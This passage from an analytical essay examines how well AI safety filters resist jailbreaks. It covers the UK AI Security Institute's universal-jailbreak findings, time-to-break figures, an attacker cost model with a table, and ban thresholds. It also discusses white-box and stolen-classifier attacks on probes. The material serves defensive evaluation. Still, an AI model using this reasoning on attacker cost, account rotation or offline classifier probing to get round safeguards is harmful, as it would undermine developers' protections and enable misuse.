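OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and warns that they may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic exempts some users from its filters after checking their organization and its security practices. OpenAI relaxes some restrictions for vetted biologists and security researchers but continues to monitor their use. Vetting makes a strict filter more tolerable for everyone else, but it gives attackers a reason to take over a trusted account, which OpenAI lists among the threats it plans for.

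### More expert time

A third kind of evaluation assumes that testers will eventually succeed and measures how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute counts a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as an unprotected model's.

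The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On questions about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second. This is good evidence of progress, but part of the increase reflects whether someone had already published a working method. The expert found and applied an already public weakness to jailbreak the first system, but had to invent a new method for the second. If that method became public and the developer did nothing, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

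The institute found that progress was very uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and systems with strong protection against biological misuse were often much easier to jailbreak in other fields. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defenses.

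The institute later ran a cybersecurity test on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks.

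The time experts take to defeat a filter should be reported with the filter's refusal rate, just as a detection rate should be reported with a false positive rate. A filter as strict as Sharma's prototype would probably take a long time to defeat, but it would also block nearly half of legitimate use. The institute's comparison of the two systems gives neither refusal rates nor computing requirements, so readers cannot tell how much of the extra time came from better filters and how much from stricter ones.

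### Bans and fixes

A universal jailbreak takes hours to find but perhaps only a minute to reuse. The earlier model of attacker cost already counts the loss of an account, but here the attacker also has to recover the cost of discovery before the developer repairs the filter. If finding a jailbreak costs H, the attacker gets n useful answers before a fix, each answer has a chance b of leading to a ban, and a new account costs A, then the average cost per answer is

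H/n + b × A

The figures in the table are invented, except for the seven hours. At $100 an hour, H is $700. The last two columns use an assumed rate of one ban per 20 answers.

| Answers before the fix | No bans | Bans, $10 per account | Bans, $1,000 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $70 | $70.50 | $120 |
| 1,000 | $0.70 | $1.20 | $50.70 |
| 100,000 | less than $0.01 | $0.51 | $50.01 |

Fast fixes raise the cost of each answer because the cost of discovery is spread over fewer answers. Bans add a cost that does not shrink with repetition, but it matters only if accounts are hard to replace. Doubling the discovery time to 14 hours would add $70 to every answer in the first row but barely change the cost per answer in the last row.

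Fixing a jailbreak does not undo the answers an attacker has already received. Someone who needs eight answers for one project may get them all in an afternoon, so the developer would have to respond within hours. The developer first has to learn of the jailbreak, which is difficult because a successful one has by definition passed the filter. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the live filters missed, and pays for reports of jailbreaks. OpenAI has a response team on duty around the clock.

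It is harder to establish how well fixes work. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but the institute could not verify the updates' effect. For Astra, OpenAI reports that known cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful attacks on its benchmark. This is useful evidence that the safeguards resist old methods, but OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and found some, which it then addressed.

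Bans can also make a jailbreak harder to find. In the test of Anthropic's last system, the one high-risk success took 30 hours, or roughly 3,400 attempts at the testers' average of about 114 per hour. If the developer closed an account after every 50 suspicious attempts, an outsider working the same way would need about 68 accounts. OpenAI does not disclose its thresholds, but it may give a suspicious account stricter limits before suspending or banning it. Bounty testers could keep going after repeated refusals, so their hours may understate how long a real attacker would need.

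The AI Security Institute claims only a temporary benefit for safeguards. Models with a given ability become cheaper to build over time, and eventually someone will release one without effective safeguards. Strong filters on the leading models can still delay cheap, widespread misuse and give others time to prepare, a period the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

### What the testers could see

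None of these evaluations reports results for attackers who had a filter's weights or could see its numerical score. Sharma's testers knew the general design and learned which of their answers had passed the grader. They most closely resembled Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker, but they could also query the real system. Testers of Anthropic's later systems also had interface access.

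OpenAI gave outside testers a little more information by letting four private companies test Astra through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. The companies found no jailbreak that both obtained forbidden help and preserved enough of the model's ability to qualify as a success, but the system card does not include the number of hours they spent testing.

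OpenAI's own testers had even more access, since they could read the model's written reasoning and the internal rules that the safeguards enforce. One part of their automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute used to run the model under attack. Readers cannot calculate the compute per successful jailbreak from this figure, because the card does not report how many attacks succeeded.

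Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activity. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacks got past image detectors that examined internal activity, but that result may not apply to text, which is harder to optimize because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. The interface tests can't show whether it does, because the testers could not calculate how a change of wording would affect the probe.

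A fully informed attacker is less of a practical threat to a probe, though, than to an image detector. Calculating the probe's score requires the model's internal activity, so this attacker must already have a copy of the model and could run it without the filter, as with open-weight models. The second classifier is a separate program, so somebody could steal it without stealing the model it protects, then test requests against it in private. None of the published hours or success rates covers that kind of attack.
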